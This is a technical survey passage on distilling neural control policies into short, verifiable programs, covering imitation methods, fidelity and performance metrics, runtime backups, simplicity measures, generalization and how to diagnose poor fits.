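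In the record of revisions, changes to the code's structure succeeded in 33% of attempts and changes to its numbers alone in 35%. But 12.8% of the structural changes brought at least a quarter of a run's total improvement, compared with 2.3% of the numerical ones. This suggests that the program's structure was usually the main obstacle. The comparison may understate the value of tuning, because a language model made the revisions and did not search over the numbers systematically.

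In *Program Distillation*, the language model acts as a teacher only by proposing code. Despite the word "distillation", the program does not learn to match recorded actions. Neither this paper nor *Code to Control* imitates a neural control policy or reports a safety proof. Some of the robot controllers would be difficult to verify because their features include sines and other non-polynomial functions, and some depend on the time since the start.

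### What a teacher still offers

A teacher supplies a target action at every state, so a hundred rollouts of 200 steps yield 20,000 target actions. A random search on reward gets only one score per rollout, or 100 in all, from the same rollouts. With target actions, least squares can also fit a simple template directly.

This works only if the teacher is fast. Zheng and colleagues had a language model choose every action in a 500-step run of balancing a pole on a cart, and it balanced the pole perfectly but took 9.4 hours. At that speed, labeling a grid of 1,000 states would take about 19 hours, so it makes more sense to have the model write the program. A small control network can label the same grid almost instantly.

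Imitation also keeps the program's behavior close to the network's, which is useful if the network still controls the system and the program serves as its backup. Zhu and colleagues expect such a backup to interrupt the network rarely. On a version of the pendulum with a 30° limit, the network alone entered the unsafe set 41 times in 1000 rollouts. The backup prevented every failure and overrode only 414 of five million decisions. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a backup trained on reward, so it isn't clear how much imitation contributed to these results.

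When the backup takes over, the command changes less abruptly if the program closely imitates the teacher. At x = 1, the teacher's action is −1. Switching to the program with θ = −0.8 changes the action by 0.2, while switching to the one with θ = −1.5, which does better on the task, changes it by 0.5.

If the program will replace the network entirely, it matters little whether the two behave alike. The engineer can use imitation to find a good starting point and then optimize the program for reward, or use a method like PROPEL. If the program has to explain or back up a network that stays in use, a different teacher doesn't solve the problem, so the engineer has to enlarge the template or accept the mismatch.

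## Judging the program: simplicity, fidelity and performance

An engineer who accepts a gap between the program and the network needs to know how large it is and whether it does harm. *Fidelity* is how closely the program's actions match the network's on a stated set of states. Those states can come from network rollouts that weren't used for fitting, or from the program's own rollouts. The engineer can also measure how well the program does its task, and use a verifier to try to prove it safe.

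These four results often conflict, even for the linear programs in the example. Each error in the table is the sum of squared action differences along one rollout from x = 1. The task is again to keep the sum of x² small, and the verifier tries only the interval [−1, 1].

| θ | Error on the teacher's rollout | Error on the program's rollout | Sum of x² | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.10 | 1.92 in six steps, then unsafe | Unsafe | Fails |
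| −0.8 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 2.64 | Succeeds |
| −1.5 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 1.04 | Succeeds |
| −2.8 | 7.6 | About 3.5 per step, without end | Grows without limit | Fails |

The unsafe program with θ = −0.69 looks nine times better on the teacher's states than the program with θ = −1.5, even though the latter is safe and does the task best. With θ = −2.8, the state alternates forever between about 1.1 and −1.1. That program is useless for the task, and the verifier rejects it even though it is safe.

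A percentage score can make a poor program look good. One common score is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the teacher's actions. On states spread evenly over [−1, 1], θ = −0.8 scores 97.4%, the unsafe θ = −0.69 scores 95.5%, and θ = −1.5 scores only 23%.

Holding some teacher states back from the fit guards against a program that has memorized its data. A tree with a thousand leaves needs this check, but a line with one fitted number is too simple to memorize anything, so its error on new teacher states will be about the same as on old ones.

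### Held-out error on a real robot

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared held-out error with success in 930 runs of a low-cost robot arm. Four kinds of neural network learned to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket by imitating between 12 and 200 demonstrations a person gave by remote control. Another 25 demonstrations were held out.

More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among networks trained on the same demonstrations, it did not predict which would do best. Ranking the different kinds of network by error almost completely reversed their ranking by success, and the kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

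Part of this reversal is an artifact, because Cowling scored some networks on longer sequences of actions than others, and errors grow with length. The main reason is that the worst kind of network never moved the arm in 96% of its runs. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person always moved. The closest thing in them is the short pause before the person starts, when standing still is the right action. After Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, the success rate rose from 5% to 49%, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

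Held-out error was much more informative about runs in which the arm started moving. Two kinds of network had nearly equal errors on sequences of the same length but succeeded in 38% and 73% of all runs. Among runs in which the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

This evidence comes from one task on one arm. The light was also dimmer than in the recordings, which probably made the freezing worse. The networks learned from a person, who can't easily say what to do in thousands of states where the arm is stuck. A teacher network can label those states in seconds, so someone fitting a short program has little reason to measure fidelity only on the teacher's rollouts.

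### When fidelity and performance part ways

A program can outperform its teacher by copying it less closely. In the key-and-door game, Garrido-Merchán added a stage that edits the extracted rules and keeps an edit only if it raises the program's *return*, the total reward with later rewards counted slightly less. When the teachers had stopped training early, the edited programs got higher returns than their teachers in all 15 repetitions, although they chose the same action in only about 71% of the states visited. On pole balancing, by contrast, the rules closely matched the network but did not get a higher return than decision trees in any of 15 repetitions.

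Fidelity does limit how much return a program can lose, but the standard limit is too loose to use. If the program disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor applied to rewards at each step. Both are 0.99 in this game, so for a program that disagrees with the neural policy in 1% of states, the upper bound on lost return is 198, although the best possible return is 0.81.

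Garrido-Merchán gets a better bound by weighting each disagreement by how much it changes the return. For fully trained teachers, this bound was typically 13,700 times tighter and equaled the actual difference of about 0.07. But computing it requires the exact value of every state, which is feasible for 16,944 states but not for a pendulum. For a physical system, the engineer has to run the program and measure how well it does.

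Even with plain imitation, the program sometimes outscores its teacher. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to ten networks, and only one tree clearly outscored its teacher. On a moon-landing task, it scored 233 and the teacher 149, possibly because the teacher had overfitted. For a two-legged runner, the tree scored 5,023 and its teacher 8,898. For a walker, the scores were 1,815 and 3,917.

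### Time to settle

Zhu and colleagues measured performance by the average number of steps until the system reached a steady state. They compared each program running alone with the network running under that program's protection, so the network column in this table shows results for the protected network. The last column shows how many times the program overrode the network in five million decisions.

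| Benchmark | Network with program as backup | Program alone | Corrections by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCMotor | 11.9 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Data center cooling | 14.6 | 40.1 | 0 |
| CartPole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 1,799 |
| Self-Driving | 145.9 | 513.6 | 236 |
| Oscillator | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 93,703 |

The backup program never acted for DCMotor or the data center, so these figures describe the network. It made fewer than one in 2,000 decisions for CartPole and about 2% for Oscillator, the only one of the five where its share was noticeable.

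The program took longer than the protected network to reach a steady state on all 15 benchmarks, with a median increase of 36%. At 0.01 seconds per step, CartPole needed about 19 seconds under the program and 7 under the protected network. The delay has almost no effect when the program is a backup that acts for a few steps at a time, but if the program replaced the network in the self-driving benchmark, the car would take three and a half times as long to reach a steady state.

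Performance measurements also need enough runs. Cowling's study usually tested each trained network in ten runs, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in its success rate. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. A program that fails in 0.3% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing 1000 runs without a failure.

### What counts as simple

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of simplicity, but it doesn't reflect how a program uses them. The three-branch pendulum program has 45 numbers, 39 of them in the guards. A person working out the action by hand needs 15 of the 45 if the first guard holds, and 41 if only the third holds. The time per action therefore depends on the state, even though the code size is fixed.

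A change that barely affects verification time can still slow the program noticeably. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of the invariant for the self-driving car from 4 to 8, the proof took about a second longer, at 25.1 seconds. But the runtime backup has to evaluate the invariant at every step, and the extra running time it adds rose from 7% to 27%.

Counting branches has similar problems. *BASIL* (2025) searches for lists of rules and scores each list by

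$$\text{performance} - \lambda \times \text{number of conditions}$$

The result depends on λ, whose scale depends on the units of the reward. For example, the acceleration program for Verma and colleagues' race car has a guard with two conditions. Allowing branches raised the reward per step by 2.10 on the harder track and by 0.07 on the easier one. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the two conditions is 0.2, so the search would keep them on the harder track and drop them on the easier one. With λ = 2, the penalty is 4, so the search would drop them on both tracks.

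A smaller program doesn't always perform worse. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for a version of the moon-landing task with continuous actions. It scored 236 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. Scores varied widely from run to run, so the exact order is uncertain, but an engineer who stopped pruning at the first large drop would have missed the 32-leaf tree, which did nearly as well as the original.

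All these measures are proxies for how easily a person can understand the program, and there is little evidence on that question. Verma and colleagues call interpretability a qualitative matter that experiments can't easily demonstrate. *DiPRL* leaves tests with human readers to future work. Ringer and Tokic point out that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if the larger tree's variables have a clear meaning.

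### Forty thousand small policies

The broadest comparison is a 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, who measured simplicity without human readers. They fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks from a public collection, across 16 tasks.

| Group | Tasks | State variables | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 8, including CartPole, Pendulum and LunarLander | 2 to 24 | 35,000 |
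| Simulated robots | Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 8 to 17 | 5,000 |
| Atari games | Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest | 20 to 452 | 400 |

The policies belonged to 15 classes. One was linear. Five were decision trees of 4 to 128 nodes, and five were *oblique* trees of the same sizes, in which a guard can combine several variables. The remaining four were small neural networks, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16.

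DAgger produced better policies than behavior cloning on both classic control and the robots. The small policies almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on the robots and the Atari games they performed well below their teachers on average, even with the best imitation method.

To compare simplicity, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain Python with no loops or array operations, which they call *unfolding*. For example, a linear policy for MountainCar becomes three formulas, one for each action, and comparisons that pick the largest result. They then measured the time per action to estimate the effort of working out one action by hand, and the file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got nearly the same values however many parameters they had, because optimized library code hid the difference.

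Which class is simplest depends on which of the two measures is used. Trees take less time per action than networks, because each decision follows a single path through the tree. But a small network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No policy class offered the best trade-off between simplicity and reward on every task. A small network had the best trade-off on LunarLander, and a tree had the best on Pong. On reward alone, networks tended to do best on classic control tasks and trees on Atari games. An engineer therefore can't choose a template in advance by looking up which class is best.

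The number of state variables was the task feature that mattered most. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict a good policy's time per action from features of its task, this number accounted for 81% of the prediction, and for 36% when the model predicted size. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong, with 20 variables, and HalfCheetah, with 17. No small policy reached the score that counts as solved for very high-dimensional games such as Seaquest, which has 180 variables and 18 possible actions. A short program for Seaquest may still exist, since the study covered only these 15 classes and ran far fewer fits on Atari than on the other tasks.

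Verification time also rose steeply with the size and running time of the small networks. Each query tested whether any state in a given range could lead to a given kind of action, such as a lander thrusting downward when close to the ground. A proof with an inductive invariant can be much harder than these single-action queries, because it also has to cover the next state.

### Do simpler programs generalize better?

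A short program has little room to memorize the details of its training task, so it might cope better with a new one. The race car results seem to confirm this, because the NDPS programs finished four new tracks on which the networks they imitated crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometers.

The 2025 re-analysis by Rajabpour and colleagues, which used more cautious networks, casts doubt on this explanation. The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds. For the cautious networks that had learned their training track, it also gives the share that finished.

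| New track | Original network | NDPS program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | Crashed | 1:40 | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | Crashed | 1:51 | 1:54 (69%) |
| Alpine-2 | Crashed | 3:16 | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | Crashed | 3:19 | 2:46 (100%) |

On Ruudskogen, the cautious networks were half a minute faster than the program, so slow driving alone doesn't explain their success. However, the 100% figures come from only four networks.

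The same re-analysis found another hidden difference in Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid. In the original comparison, the programs received only the cells next to the robot as input, while one type of network received the whole grid. After training on small grids, that network scored almost zero on all five tasks on 100 × 100 grids, while the programs scored perfectly on two. Rajabpour and colleagues then gave a simple network the programs' limited view, plus its own last action, and it scored perfectly on four of the five tasks at that size.

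Programs kept a slight advantage in a parking task with less room to maneuver than in training. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of 15 networks did, but on average the networks solved 18% of the cases and the programs 16%. Programs did far better than networks in a maze with wide corridors. There, a language model wrote a standard path-finding algorithm that works on a maze of any size, while the networks failed even at the size they were trained on. However, that program reads the position of every wall, and the task was supposed to let the agent sense only the cells around it.

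A result from Garrido-Merchán distinguishes the effect of a program's shortness from the effect of its choice of variables. Nine rules, fitted on an 8 × 8 grid and written in terms of relations between objects, achieved a return of 0.95 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.99 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that tested exact grid coordinates did equally well on the training size but had a return of zero on the other sizes. Both programs are readable, so readability alone wasn't enough for them to generalize. Short programs probably generalize well when their few variables keep the same meaning in the new environment, and a network given the same variables often can too.

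### Tracing a bad result to its cause

A program that performs badly may have a poor template, a failed search, the wrong training states or a bad teacher. A few inexpensive tests can usually tell these apart:

1. Run the teacher from the same start states. If it becomes unsafe too, a faithful copy will inherit the problem, as it would in the Oscillator benchmark.
2. Fit the program by least squares on a large, fixed set of states. If a sizable error remains and more states don't reduce it, the template can't match the teacher.
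3. Repeat the search from several starting points and with several random seeds, and score all the results on the same states. If the scores vary widely, the search is unreliable.
4. Compare the error on the teacher's states with the error on the program's own. If it is low on the teacher's and high on the program's, the fit used the wrong states.
5. If both errors are low but the program still does badly, look for rare states in which a small error is costly. The distance may need to give them more weight.

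The behavior-cloning program in the example, with θ = −0.55, was fitted to teacher rollouts near zero and becomes unsafe when started from 0.9. The teacher stays safe from the same start, so it isn't the cause of the failure. The search isn't either, because least squares gives the same answer every time. The program's error is tiny on the states the teacher visits but large on the states the program itself visits, so the problem is the choice of training states. After one round of DAgger, θ is −0.856 and the mean squared error on [−1, 1] is 0.0068. No line can have an error below 0.0057 on that interval, so most of the remaining error comes from the linear template.

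The causes can overlap. With the cubic template, the original rollouts would have been enough, because a cubic program that matches the teacher exactly near zero matches it everywhere. The engineer could have fixed the same failure with either better states or one more term.

Consistent results across restarts don't prove that the search works. The standard tree-fitting algorithm returns the same tree every time on the same data, but for the game Tennis it missed a first split that a person found by hand.

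A safe teacher can also be a poor choice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog learned to walk. Five teachers each trained with a different amount of random noise in their movements, and the imitators then learned in an environment with one of these noise levels. The teacher trained at that level was not the best one to imitate. Imitators did better with teachers whose actions they could predict more accurately, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. If the template seems too weak, it may be worth trying a smoother teacher before adding terms.

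A failed proof doesn't by itself show that the program is unsafe. The invariant's degree may be too low, as with the pendulum, or too high for the solver. For the line of eight cars, Zhu and colleagues found an invariant when they set the degree to 2 or 4 but ran out of time at degree 8. Polynomials of degree at most 8 include all those of degree 4, so the timeout probably reflects the size of the search and not an unsafe program.

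The engineer can try other degrees first, then a smaller set of start states. If the proof still fails for starts close to a single state, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the teacher is unsafe from there or that the sketch is too weak.

Only a rollout that reaches an unsafe state proves a program unsafe. In the example, the proof with the interval [−1, 1] fails for both θ = −0.69 and θ = −2.8, but only the program with θ = −0.69 has such a rollout. That program needs a different θ, while the one with θ = −2.8 needs only a wider interval for its proof.
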